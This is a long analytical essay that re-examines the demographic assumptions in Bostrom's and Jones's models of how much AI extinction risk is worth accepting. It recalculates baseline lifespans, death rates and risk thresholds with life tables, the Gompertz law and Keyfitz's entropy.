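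Bostrom does not include homicide in his examples of deaths that superintelligence could reduce. AI might reduce homicide by making people richer or helping the police solve more crimes. But homicide depends heavily on guns, gangs and the drug trade, and governments already know of measures they choose not to take. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* finds that deaths from interpersonal violence have generally declined worldwide, but the trend has worsened in the regions with the most violence.

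According to the same analysis, deaths from war and terrorism have fluctuated over the past three decades without a steady trend. War causes very few of the deaths in the US figures, but it matters elsewhere. UNICEF calculates that people aged 5 to 24 in fragile and conflict-affected countries are 2.8 times as likely to die as those in other countries.

### Infections, childbirth and cancer

Superintelligence would presumably be best at preventing deaths from disease, since curing disease is largely a scientific problem. But few young adults in rich countries die of disease. Of the 29,953 Americans aged 15 to 24 who died in 2024, 1,421 died of cancer and 179 of flu and pneumonia.

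Infections and childbirth kill many more young people in poor countries than in rich ones, often because existing medicine doesn't reach them. UNICEF estimates that if every country matched the average death rates of high-income countries, 4.8 million of the 12 million deaths expected at ages 5 to 24 before 2030 would be prevented. Preventing these deaths requires clinics, roads and money more than new discoveries. AI could help by making poor countries richer or by standing in for scarce doctors. A malaria vaccine that lasts for life would also help. Cancer is a better example of a disease where better science would save many young people, because even the best hospitals can't cure every patient.

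### How the lifespan changes when AI prevents some of these deaths

The example below starts from 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year and divides them by cause in proportion to US deaths at ages 15 to 24 in 2024. It then reduces the deaths from each cause by an assumed percentage. The 80% for road crashes comes from the Waymo comparisons. The other percentages are guesses. They are high for the diseases, where superintelligence should help most, and low for suicide and homicide, where there is little evidence.

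| Cause | Deaths per 100,000 | Assumed reduction | Deaths left | Lifespan if only this cause changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 15.7 | 80% | 3.1 | 1,740 years |
| Poisoning | 8.0 | 50% | 4.0 | 1,520 years |
| Other accidents | 3.6 | 25% | 2.7 | 1,450 years |
| Suicide | 13.8 | 25% | 10.4 | 1,500 years |
| Homicide | 11.1 | 25% | 8.3 | 1,490 years |
| Cancer and heart disease | 5.3 | 80% | 1.1 | 1,520 years |
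| All other causes | 12.4 | 50% | 6.2 | 1,570 years |
| All together | 70.0 | 49% | 35.8 | 2,790 years |

With these assumptions, AI prevents about half of the deaths, and lifespan almost doubles, from 1,430 years to 2,790. If AI prevents a share r of all deaths, lifespan grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), whatever the causes of death are. Preventing half of all deaths therefore doubles lifespan, and preventing 90% multiplies it by ten.

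The gains in the last column, which come from making each change alone, add up to about 780 years, but making all the changes together adds 1,360. Preventing a death adds more years when other causes of death are also rarer, because a person who avoids a fatal car crash then has longer left to live.

In this example, preventing accidents, suicides and homicides adds more years than curing disease. If AI cured every disease in the table but prevented none of those other deaths, lifespan would rise to only about 1,910 years, compared with 5,650 years if it prevented all of them but cured nothing. The gain from medicine could be even smaller, because Bostrom's 0.07% is meant for healthy people and so already excludes some deaths from disease.

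### Whether a 300-year-old would face the same risks

The example assumes that people will keep dying of the same things as today's young adults for centuries, which a young body doesn't guarantee. The next table gives the lifespan of someone who could die only by accident, suicide or homicide. It uses CDC's death counts and the population of each age group implied by Ahmad and colleagues' death rates.

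| Age group, US, 2024 | Deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide per 100,000 | Lifespan if nothing else killed people |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 50 | 2,000 years |
| 25–34 | 77 | 1,290 years |
| 35–44 | 92 | 1,090 years |
| 45–54 | 87 | 1,150 years |

Americans in their late thirties are nearly twice as likely to die in these ways as those aged 15 to 24. Ageing explains little of the difference, because accidental poisoning causes two-thirds of accidental deaths at ages 35 to 44. If permanently young people took the same risks as today's 40-year-olds, they would live less than 1,400 years on average, even if no disease killed anyone.

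Suicide might become more common too. Worldwide, the rate rises with age and peaks at 37.8 per 100,000 among people aged 85 to 89, according to *Global burden and trends of self-harm from 1990 to 2021*. Illness and frailty probably explain much of the rise, and rejuvenation would remove them, but not grief or loneliness. If the suicide rate in the worked example started at 37.8 instead of 13.8, before any of the reductions were applied, lifespan would fall from 1,430 years to about 1,060.

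Other risks should shrink. Falls killed 43,020 Americans over 65 in 2024, but people with young bones and good balance would survive most of them. A 300-year-old would also have outlived the heart defects and other congenital conditions that kill some people in their twenties. Three centuries of experience might make people better drivers, though they may no longer drive by then.

Causes of death that are rare at 20 matter only if they become more common over time. Drowning kills about 1 in 90,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 each year. If that rate and the total death rate both stay constant, drowning causes the same small share of deaths over 1,400 years as it does in one year. Suppose instead that a disease takes more than a century to develop, first appears at 150, and then kills 0.1% of people a year. Average lifespan would drop from 1,400 years to about 670. No existing data could rule such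 a disease out, because nobody has reached 150. But even the oldest people alive at the launch would take decades to reach that age, which would give a superintelligence time to look for a cure.

### War, pandemics and collapse

Even death rates based on decades of data leave out the largest disasters. The estimates from You and colleagues include deaths from wars, famines and epidemics between 1990 and 2024, but that period had no world war, no nuclear war and no pandemic that killed a large share of the young.

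An added 0.1% risk of death each year reduces average lifespan from 1,400 years to 1/(1/1,400 + 0.001) = 583 years. While that risk remains, lifespan rises only to 737 years if AI halves all other deaths, and to 1,000 if it prevents them all.

Published estimates of such risks vary widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament for experts on these risks and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

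If we assume that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of people, the experts' answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.1% for one person, and the superforecasters' about 0.02%. The corresponding lifespans are about 590 and 1,060 years. However, both groups included AI among the dangers, and it accounted for about half of the experts' extinction risk. Bostrom's rule already includes the chance that the launch kills everyone, so using these numbers in full would count some of that danger twice.

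In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. Without AI, about 7% remains, mostly from engineered pandemics and from technologies that don't exist yet. This is 0.08% a year, or a lifespan of about 670 years, if everyone dies in such a catastrophe. Ord's definition also includes a permanent collapse that some people survive, so the effect on lifespan would be smaller.

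Disagreement about the risk raises the expected lifespan, for the same reason that differences in people's death rates do. If the added risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.2% a year, the lifespans are 1,230 and 370 years, which average 800. The average risk of 0.105% gives a lifespan of only 570 years.

How long the risk lasts matters even more. The forecasts cover less than a century and don't imply that the danger continues for a thousand years. If the 0.1% annual risk disappears a hundred years after launch, lifespan falls from 1,400 years to about 1,270, compared with 583 if the risk is permanent. People who expect humanity to solve these problems within a few generations can therefore accept a high estimate of the current risk and still expect very long lives.

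Bostrom thinks advanced AI could end the danger. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people want, might help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. He also expects that, without superintelligence, the risks will grow as other powerful technologies appear. This is a reasonable reply, but AI could also help someone design a bioweapon or start a war. An AI that obeys its users might even make such misuse easier, unless somebody prevents it.

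The same dangers would shorten life only slightly without AI. With a constant death rate, an extra 0.1% risk of death a year reduces Bostrom's 40 years to 38.5, because most people would die of something else first. If this risk were the same with and without AI, the acceptable-risk threshold would fall only from 97% to 93%.

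## The 40-year baseline: how long people would live without advanced AI

Bostrom's estimate that people would live another 40 years without superintelligence comes from a subtraction in a footnote. World life expectancy at birth is roughly 73, the median age of the world's population is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference to 40. In an appendix, he then divides one by 40 to get a baseline death rate (m0) of 2.5% a year. The subtraction gives an answer a few years too low, which hardly matters, but the division is a bigger problem because it gives a death rate more than three times the real one.

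### The average remaining life of people now alive

Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates their remaining years, because people who have already reached that age live, on average, to an older age than the average newborn. The error is small in the US, where few people die young. A 40-year-old there can expect 41.0 more years, while subtraction gives 39.0. The error is larger worldwide because a larger share of children die. A 30-year-old can expect about 47 more years, compared with 43 from subtraction.

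Using the median age causes a separate problem. Sanderson and Scherbov (2005), in *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*, point out that remaining life expectancy at the median age is the median remaining life expectancy of the whole population, since half of all people are younger and have more years to come. For Japan in 2000, it was 41.1 years. But Bostrom's go/no-go rule adds up everybody's years, so it needs the mean:

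L0 = the sum over all ages a of w(a)·e(a),

where w(a) is the share of the population aged a and e(a) is the remaining life expectancy at that age. The table below is an illustrative version for the world. Its inputs are rounded approximations to the estimates in the UN's *World Population Prospects* of 2024, which Bostrom also uses.

| Age | Share of world population | Average years left | Share × years |
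|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 33% | 66 | 21.8 |
| 20–39 | 30% | 47 | 14.1 |
| 40–59 | 23% | 30 | 6.9 |
| 60–79 | 12% | 15 | 1.8 |
| 80+ | 2% | 7 | 0.1 |
| All ages | 100% | | 44.7 |

The average person alive today has about 45 years left at current death rates. Rounding could make this estimate wrong by a year or so, but not by five. Using 45 years instead of 40 lowers the acceptable-risk threshold from 97.1% to 96.8%.

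We can check calculations like this one against a stationary population, which has the same number of births every year and death rates that never change. Goldstein's *Life lived equals life left in stationary populations* states that the average age in such a population equals the average number of years left. *Stationary Population Dynamics Reveal a Structural Typology of Global Aging* credits Brouard and Carey with independently discovering a stronger version. In this version, if 2% of the population is under the age of 3, exactly 2% has no more than three years to live.

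The number of people aged r is proportional to S(r), the share of newborns who survive to r. The people with exactly r years left are those at each age a who will die at age a + r. Added up over all ages a, their number is proportional to the share of newborns who die after age r, which is also S(r). Age and remaining years therefore have the same distribution and the same average.

For the 2024 US life table, the average age in the stationary population is the area under x·S(x) divided by the area under S(x), or 3,260/79.0 = 41.3 years. Average years left equal average age in a stationary population, so a stationary US population would also have 41.3 years left on average, close to Bostrom's 40. The world's population is younger than a stationary one, with an average age of about 34, so on average people have more years left than they have lived.

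By the same numbers, people now alive have lived 41.3 years on average and have 41.3 to go, so their average lifespan will be 82.6 years, compared with 79.0 for a newborn. Wrigley-Field and Feehan (2021) call the average lifespan of the living in a stationary population "a length-biased life expectancy". Someone who lives to 90 is part of the population for 90 years, while a baby who dies at one is part of it for only one. Long-lived people therefore make up a larger share of the population at any moment than of births.

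### Why 2.5% a year is too high

Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a population of about 8.2 billion. His model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which would mean 205 million deaths a year.

Over five years, the model has 1 − exp(−5 × 0.025) = 12% of people dying, or about 960 million. At 170,000 deaths a day, the total is 310 million, a little under 4%. (Counting only people alive at the start changes this slightly. They grow older, which adds deaths, but children born later drop out of the count.)

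An average of 40 remaining years of life and a death rate of 0.76% a year are both reasonable figures. They look inconsistent only because the model assumes a constant death rate. If people of every age died at a rate of 0.76% a year, they would live another 132 years on average. A constant rate is a single number, so it can be set to match either the average remaining lifespan or the current number of deaths, but not both.

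The gap between 2.5% and 0.76% has two causes of about equal size. One is the shape of the survival curve. *Interpreting changes in life expectancy during temporary mortality shocks* explains that a period life table describes a hypothetical stationary population, in which life expectancy is the average age at death. Births equal deaths each year and people live 73 years on average, so a stationary world population would have an annual death rate of 1/73, or 1.37%. That is little more than half of 2.5%, even though its people would have roughly 40 years left, because most of them are young or middle-aged and unlikely to die soon.

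The other cause is that decades of growth have left the world with many more young people than a stationary population would have. This lowers the death rate from 1.37% to 0.76%.

An age-structured model gets both figures right. It starts with the number of people at each age and follows each group along its own part of the survival curve. Someone aged a has a chance S(a + t)/S(a) of being alive t years from now, so the share of today's population still alive is

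A(t) = the sum over all ages a of w(a)·S(a + t)/S(a).

The area under A(t) is the average remaining life, and A(t) initially falls at the current death rate. For a stationary population, A(t) is the number of years lived after age t divided by the number lived from birth. The 2024 US life table lists both numbers. The next table compares this A(t) with the one given by a constant death rate of 1/41.3, which has the same average remaining life.

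| Years from now | Still alive, constant death rate | Still alive, US life table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.6% | 93.7% |
| 20 | 61.6% | 74.9% |
| 40 | 38.0% | 50.1% |
| 60 | 23.4% | 26.4% |
| 80 | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 8.9% | 0.1% |

As with newborns, the constant death rate produces too many early deaths and too many implausibly long lives. At that rate, nearly 9% of people alive today, including some who are already old, would still be alive in a century.

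These errors cancel in the go/no-go rule but not in the choice of a launch date, because the loss from waiting depends on how many people die in the next few years. If each of them would otherwise have lived 1,400 years, a one-year delay loses 35 years of life per person, averaged over the population, at a death rate of 2.5%, but about 11 years at 0.76%. The model therefore overstates the loss from a short delay by a factor of about three, and correcting it would make its launch dates later.

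In a note above the forum version, Bostrom recommends not fixating on the specific numbers. That advice is fair for the 40-year figure, which is close enough for a rule of thumb, but less convincing for the death rate, because his paper is about timing and the correct rate can be calculated from the daily death toll in its introduction.

### Allowing for medical progress

The 45-year figure is a period estimate, so it leaves out future medical progress. Bell and Miller say cohort tables are better for projecting a population when mortality is expected to change.

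In the UK projections from the Office for National Statistics, cohort life expectancy is 6.9 years higher than period life expectancy for a newborn girl and 4.6 years higher for a woman of 26. The gap must shrink towards zero for very old people, who won't live to see much progress. For illustration, suppose the gap averages 6 years for people under 20, 4 years at ages 20 to 39, 2 years at 40 to 59 and half a year at 60 to 79. The average weighted by the world's age structure is then nearly 4 years, which raises the baseline from 45 to just under 50. The true gap could be larger, because poor countries have more room to catch up.

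Again, this makes little difference if AI brings 1,400 years of life. But in Bostrom's modest case, where people have 60 years left after a launch, raising the baseline from 40 to 49 years lowers the threshold from 33% to 18%.

These projections assume that death rates keep falling, and recent research suggests that gains in life expectancy are slowing. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Most of these people are still alive, so the paper uses six forecasting methods, including the UN's, to estimate their future death rates. It then compares the results with the record of people born between 1900 and 1938.

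In the earlier period, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that rate had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods forecast a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years, which is 37% to 52% slower, and none of the cohorts reaches an average of 100.

Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already known. Some methods predicted too little progress. In the leading countries, each method's typical error was between 13% and 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. The Lee–Carter model, a standard method in demography, had the 79% error, which is large enough to make its forecast weak evidence. The method with the smallest error still predicts a 37% slowdown.

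However, the slowdown matters less for AI risk calculations than its size suggests. Much of the earlier progress came from saving small children, and rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent. In Switzerland, the study's main example, ages up to 5 account for 54% of the slowdown and ages up to 20 for 70%. Nearly everyone alive today has survived early childhood, so smaller gains there don't shorten the time they have left. Their future depends mostly on death rates after 60, which account for only 5% of the slowdown. Improvements at these ages added 0.11 years per cohort in the earlier period and are forecast to add 0.09 in the later one.

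So the study gives little reason to drop the cohort correction, at least for rich countries. Andrade and colleagues also test what faster medical progress could achieve. When they double the forecast rate of decline in deaths, the Swiss gain rises from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the 0.52 of the earlier period. Over the 61 years between the 1939 and 2000 cohorts, the extra 0.12 adds up to about seven years for people born in 2000. If ordinary medicine improved twice as fast as expected, the baseline would therefore be a few years higher, still far below 1,400 years.

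### Life extension without superintelligence

A breakthrough against ageing itself could extend lives much more, and it might come from ordinary research or weaker AI rather than superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from either source could make the best launch date for superintelligence considerably later. People would then have less to lose by waiting for AI to become safer.

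He adds that the treatments wouldn't even have to exist yet. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safe launch would, by his estimate, carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He seems to be adding five years at the present death rate to 45 years at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to 9.5 years at the present rate.

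But that calculation treats slower ageing as if it were a lower death rate. Someone who is 75 when ageing slows by 90% would face roughly the death rate of a person in their late seventies for the next 45 years, so most such people would die before the launch. A 30-year-old would do far better than Bostrom's figure suggests, because their body would still be in its thirties at the end of the wait. His example works for the old only if the treatment also reverses existing damage, though it works for the young without that.

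To test how the death rate affects timing, Bostrom lets it fall to 1/1,400 as soon as AI is capable enough to launch. With a discount rate of 3%, the best pause before launching gets longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains in this model come soon after that point and impatience for a better life becomes a stronger reason to launch than the fear of dying. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the pauses become much longer in the cases where AI is still very dangerous. He also tries doubling the death rate to 1/20, which shortens the pauses somewhat.

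He thinks a sudden change at that point is more likely to be for the worse. New medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people, while weaker AI could help someone build a bioweapon fairly quickly.

In the comments on the forum version, one reader objected that this analysis doesn't address the main question of how likely such a breakthrough is in the next 20 to 40 years. The reader noted that Bostrom's paper works through eight scenarios for safety research and three discount rates, but includes the most reasonable alternative way to save people's lives only as a sensitivity check. Another reader defended the paper for modelling the possibility at all. The first replied that modelling what would happen if death rates fell doesn't show how likely they are to fall, and that the main tables in effect set this chance near zero.

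In reply to a comment about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Longevity medicine would be easier to spread, though expensive treatments might not reach most of the world, and "so far, technical progress has been slow". He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up this progress, and counts this as a reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He also warned that a nuclear war, a pandemic or a general breakdown of order could do great damage in the meantime.

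This is a sensible case for a low probability, but it doesn't supply one, and Bostrom later told the first reader that his remarks contained nothing numerical. The omission matters a good deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ordinary research makes 1,400-year lives possible in 30 years' time, when two-thirds of the people now alive are still around. The baseline becomes

0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × (26 + ⅔ × 1,400) = about 136 years,

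where 26 is a rough figure for the years that the average person lives before the breakthrough. The baseline triples, and the threshold falls from 97% to about 90%. With a 50% chance, the baseline is about 500 years and the threshold 64%. No other plausible correction to the 40 years comes close to this.

The effect depends on the breakthrough being as powerful as the one Bostrom expects from superintelligence. If it added only 20 years to each survivor's life, a 10% chance of it would raise the baseline by little more than a year. So the reader's objection is weak unless medicine can extend life radically without superintelligence, rather than by only another decade or two.

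### Who gains from waiting

The average is 45 years, but individuals differ greatly. The next table applies the go/no-go rule to Americans of different ages, using the 2024 life table. The last two columns give the highest risk people of each age would accept if a successful launch gave them 1,400 years, or if it added 20 years to their remaining life expectancy.

| Age now | Years left | Chance of dying within 20 years | Threshold if AI gives 1,400 years | Threshold if AI adds 20 years |
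|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0 | 1.1% | 94.4% | 20.2% |
| 20 | 59.7 | 2.5% | 95.7% | 25.1% |
| 40 | 41.0 | 8.1% | 97.1% | 32.8% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 33.4% | 98.3% | 45.9% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 96.4% | 99.3% | 68.0% |

If AI adds 1,400 years of life, even newborns would accept almost any risk under this rule. If it adds 20, an 80-year-old would accept more than three times as much risk as a newborn.

Age matters even more when waiting makes AI safer. Suppose a 20-year delay removed all risk of extinction, and ignore the years lived during it. A 20-year-old would gain from the delay if the present risk were above 2.5%, which is their chance of dying in those 20 years. For a 60-year-old, the risk would have to be above 33%, and for an 80-year-old, above 96%. With Bostrom's constant death rate, the threshold is 39% at every age, so his model treats a 20-year-old like someone over 60.

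Bostrom recognises that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, although his formulas leave this out. He also notes that people care about each other, so a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren, while they might want an earlier launch for her sake. He expects these two effects to roughly cancel. In a footnote, he adds that if the people who control the launch are never very old or sick, they may always find it in their interest to wait a few more decades, and so may their successors.

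Older people also miss out on more of the future progress in medicine. In the UK, cohort life expectancy is 90.2 for a girl born in 2024 and 88.6 for a woman aged 26, even though the woman has already survived 26 years of risk. Bostrom suggests that in rich countries total lifespan is shortest for people now around 80, because they have missed most of the progress, and longer again for those who have already reached a very old age. He concludes that a policy that favours people with short lives should launch advanced AI sooner.

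He makes a similar argument about poor countries. Although their populations are younger, he says, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He adds this to the case for launching early on behalf of the worst-off. One of the two papers he cites, by Sanderson and Scherbov, covers only Germany, Japan and the United States.

The claim appears to be wrong. The UN estimates that Nigeria's life expectancy at birth is about 55 years, one of the lowest in the world, and its median age is about 18. Japan's life expectancy is about 85, one of the highest, and its median age is about 49. Subtracting median age from life expectancy, as Bostrom does, gives 37 years left for Nigeria and 36 for Japan. But this method underestimates the time left, especially in Nigeria, where roughly one child in eight dies before 18. Nigerians who reach 18 have about 45 years left, compared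 with about 37 for a Japanese person of 49. Japan's figure has been falling because its population is ageing faster than its death rates are improving, and Sanderson and Scherbov forecast a drop to 35.0 years by 2040.

On this measure, the typical Nigerian has more time to wait for safer AI than the typical Japanese person, because differences in age between countries outweigh differences in health. Within a country, poor people still tend to die sooner than richer people of the same age, so Bostrom's argument may hold there.

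## Jones's 200 years: cutting the death rate in half

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a baseline death rate of 1% a year. That is close to the share of people who die each year, but a constant 1% rate implies a life expectancy of 100 years, more than any country has today. Bostrom's 2.5% fits the years people have left but overstates the number of deaths. Jones then supposes that AI halves the death rate to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. This increases the acceptable-risk threshold from 4.9% to 29.0%, or from 1.9% to 26.5% if people are more averse to risk.

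These results depend on the assumption that halving the death rate doubles life expectancy. When the risk of death rises with age, halving the death rate at every age adds only about eight years.

### How the model works

The simpler of the paper's two models holds lifespans fixed and is used to calculate how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might end the world in any given year. The 200-year figure comes from the other model, in which the only choice is whether to launch AI or never launch it. A launch kills everyone at once with probability δ. Otherwise it makes people richer and may also lower their death rate.

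| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ* | Acceptable-risk threshold for δ | The result |
| g0, g1 | Yearly growth in consumption per person, without and with AI | 2%, 10% |
| m0, m1 | Baseline and post-AI death rates | 1%, 0.5% |
| ρ | Discount rate | See r |
| b | Birth rate | See r |
| r | ρ − b | 1% |
| c | Consumption per person | 1 today |
| γ | Risk aversion, or how fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 or 3 |
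| ū | The most that a year of life can be worth, however rich people are | 7 or 6.5 |

A year of life at consumption c is worth

u(c) = ū − 1/((γ − 1)·c^(γ−1)).

Jones chooses ū so that a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. This ratio is based on US figures. A typical estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year, while consumption is about $40,000 a year.

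The model adds up the value of everyone's years, now and in the future, and discounts later ones. The population grows at b − m, the birth rate minus the death rate, and consumption grows at g. For each person alive at the start, the total is then

U(g, m) = ū/(r + m) − 1/((γ − 1)·(r + m + (γ − 1)g)).

A launch is worthwhile if (1 − δ)·U(g1, m1) is greater than U(g0, m0), so the threshold is

δ* = 1 − U(g0, m0)/U(g1, m1).

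This has the same form as Bostrom's 1 − L0/L1, with discounted welfare in place of years of life. For γ = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

- Without AI, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With AI that only speeds up growth, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, and the threshold is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.
- With AI that also halves the death rate, U = 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.0, and the threshold is 1 − 325/458.0 = 29.0%.

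### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

The next table splits the result into its two parts. The middle column, added to Jones's figures for illustration, shows the case where AI halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Faster growth only | Half the death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

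When γ is 2 or 3, nearly all of the threshold comes from longer life. A year is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7 (for γ = 2) or 6.5 (for γ = 3), so even unlimited wealth would raise that value by at most a sixth. Part of that increase would happen without AI, because consumption doubles every 35 years at 2% growth. Jones calculates that if AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day but didn't change mortality, the threshold would be only 7.1% for γ = 2.

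Extra years have no such ceiling, because each is worth as much as any other, apart from discounting. At r = 1%, a constant death rate of 1% gives 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years, and a rate of 0.5% gives 1/0.015 = 66.7. This gain of a third gives a threshold of 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%, before counting any wealth. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change a person's chance of being alive.

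With γ close to 1, the value of a year of life has practically no upper limit, and wealth alone justifies a 35% risk of extinction. If γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

The thresholds of 29.0% and 26.5% come from the working paper. Jones later revised the model and published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024). *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) describes a version that separates the rate at which people discount their own future from the rate at which a government discounts the welfare of future generations. In that version, AI that doubles lifespans and makes people infinitely rich justifies a risk of about 25%. Jones's October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a threshold of 2% or less for faster growth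 when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% if death rates also halve. The later figures are a little lower, but longer life still accounts for most of the threshold.

### What halving death rates does when people age

Under the Gompertz law, the death rate at age x is a·exp(bx), where b is now the speed at which the death rate rises with age, not Jones's birth rate. Half of that is

½·a·exp(bx) = a·exp(b·(x − ln 2/b)).

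Halving a person's death rate gives them the death rate of someone ln 2/b years younger, where ln 2/b is the time the death rate takes to double, or 7.3 years when b is 0.095. If every death rate halved, a 70-year-old would have the death rate that a 62.7-year-old has now, and the whole curve would shift 7.3 years to the right. Since hardly anyone dies in the first 7.3 years of life, life expectancy would rise by almost exactly the same amount, which is 9% of 79 years.

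With a constant death rate, by contrast, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so halving the rate doubles it.

A real life table gives nearly the same answer as the Gompertz law. Halving the death rate at every age halves the sum of the death rates up to that age, so the survival curve S(x) becomes its square root. In the 2024 US life table, 59.0% of newborns reach 80. With half the death rates, √0.590 = 76.8% would. The share reaching 100 would rise from 2.1% to 14.5%. The next table is an illustrative calculation of remaining life expectancy at several ages under the new curve, interpolated between the 20-year steps of the condensed table. The last column applies Bostrom's simple rule, which counts undiscounted years and ignores wealth.

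| Age | Years left at 2024 US death rates | Years left if every death rate halves | Acceptable-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 87 | 9% |
| 20 | 60 | 67 | 11% |
| 40 | 41 | 48 | 15% |
| 60 | 24 | 30 | 20% |
| 80 | 9 | 13 | 30% |

Halving the death rate raises life expectancy at birth by 7.9 years, slightly more than the Gompertz law predicts, because some Americans die young for reasons unrelated to ageing. Older people gain fewer years, but the gain is a larger share of the years they have left, so the thresholds rise with age. If the death rate were the same at every age, the threshold would be 50% for everyone.

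### Keyfitz's entropy

In 1977 the demographer Nathan Keyfitz proposed a general measure of how much a proportional cut in death rates lengthens life. It has become known as Keyfitz's entropy, and its formula is

entropy = −∫S(x)·ln S(x) dx / ∫S(x) dx.

Entropy is the average number of years people lose by dying, divided by life expectancy at birth. The years a person loses are the remaining life expectancy of others their age. An entropy of 0.2 means that cutting every death rate by 1% raises life expectancy by about 0.2%.

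If the death rate is constant, a person who dies loses a full average lifetime, so the entropy is 1. Under the Gompertz law, the average loss is close to 1/b, or 10.5 years, and the entropy is 10.5/79 = 0.13. The 2024 US life table gives a loss of about 11.8 years and an entropy of 0.15. Cutting US death rates by 1% at every age would add 0.118 years to life expectancy, or about six weeks. In Jones's model, the same cut adds a year to a life expectancy of 100 years.

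The measure is exact only for small changes. Multiplying 11.8 years by 50% gives 5.9 years, but halving the death rate adds 7.9. The gap arises because someone whose death is put off also benefits from lower death rates in later years. This extra benefit is negligible when the cut is small.

Entropy is low in rich countries because most people there die in old age, when they have few years left to lose. It is higher where many children die. So as a country becomes healthier, the same proportional cut in death rates tends to add a smaller percentage to life expectancy. In the constant death rate model, that percentage never changes.

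### Recalculating the thresholds

To see how much the doubling matters, we can keep everything else in Jones's model and replace it with a gain of about 9%. A life expectancy of 109 years instead of 100 corresponds to a constant death rate of about 0.92%. For γ = 2, welfare after a successful launch is then

7/0.0192 − 1/0.1192 = 364.6 − 8.4 = 356.2,

and the threshold is 1 − 325/356.2 = 8.8%. For γ = 3, welfare without AI is 6.5/0.02 − 0.5/0.06 = 316.7. With AI it is

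6.5/0.0192 − 0.5/0.2192 = 338.5 − 2.3 = 336.3,

which gives a threshold of 5.8%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | No change in death rate | Death rate of 0.92% | Death rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 8.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 26.5% |

Longer life now adds 3.9 percentage points to the threshold in both rows, compared with more than 24 points in Jones's version.

This is only a rough correction, because a constant death rate of 0.92% gives the right life expectancy but the wrong survival curve. Some of its extra years belong to people who live for several centuries, and discounting makes those years almost worthless. Applying Jones's growth and discount rates directly to the US survival curves gives a newborn thresholds of about 12% and 8%. The thresholds would be higher for middle-aged people, since seven extra years are a larger share of the time they have left. These thresholds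 are well above the 4.9% and 1.9% for growth alone, so longer life still matters, but for most ages they are far below the thresholds in the working paper.

Halving the death rate has an even larger effect when the model gives more weight to the future. Jones lowers r to −0.45% and assumes infinite wealth after a launch. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold is about 91% whether γ is 2 or 3. With a death rate of 0.92% instead, the threshold is 17% for γ = 2 and 15% for γ = 3.

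### What would double life expectancy

Under the Gompertz law, each halving of death rates adds the same 7.3 years. Cutting them to a tenth adds ln 10/0.095 = 24 years, and cutting them to a hundredth adds 48. To go from 80 years to 160, the cut would have to be

exp(0.095 × 80) = exp(7.6), or about 2,000-fold,

which is roughly eleven halvings in a row. A 90-year-old American, who now has a nearly 14% chance of dying within a year, would have a chance of 0.007%, a tenth of the present figure for a 20-year-old. The 20-year-old's own chance would fall to about one in 2.8 million. Medicine couldn't achieve that by itself, because most people who die at 20 die from external causes.

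Slower ageing is a more plausible way to double life expectancy. If the Gompertz curve starts at the same level but the death rate rises half as fast, doubling every 14.6 years instead of every 7.3, life expectancy goes from 80 years to about 145. Reaching 160 requires slowing ageing to about 45% of its present speed.

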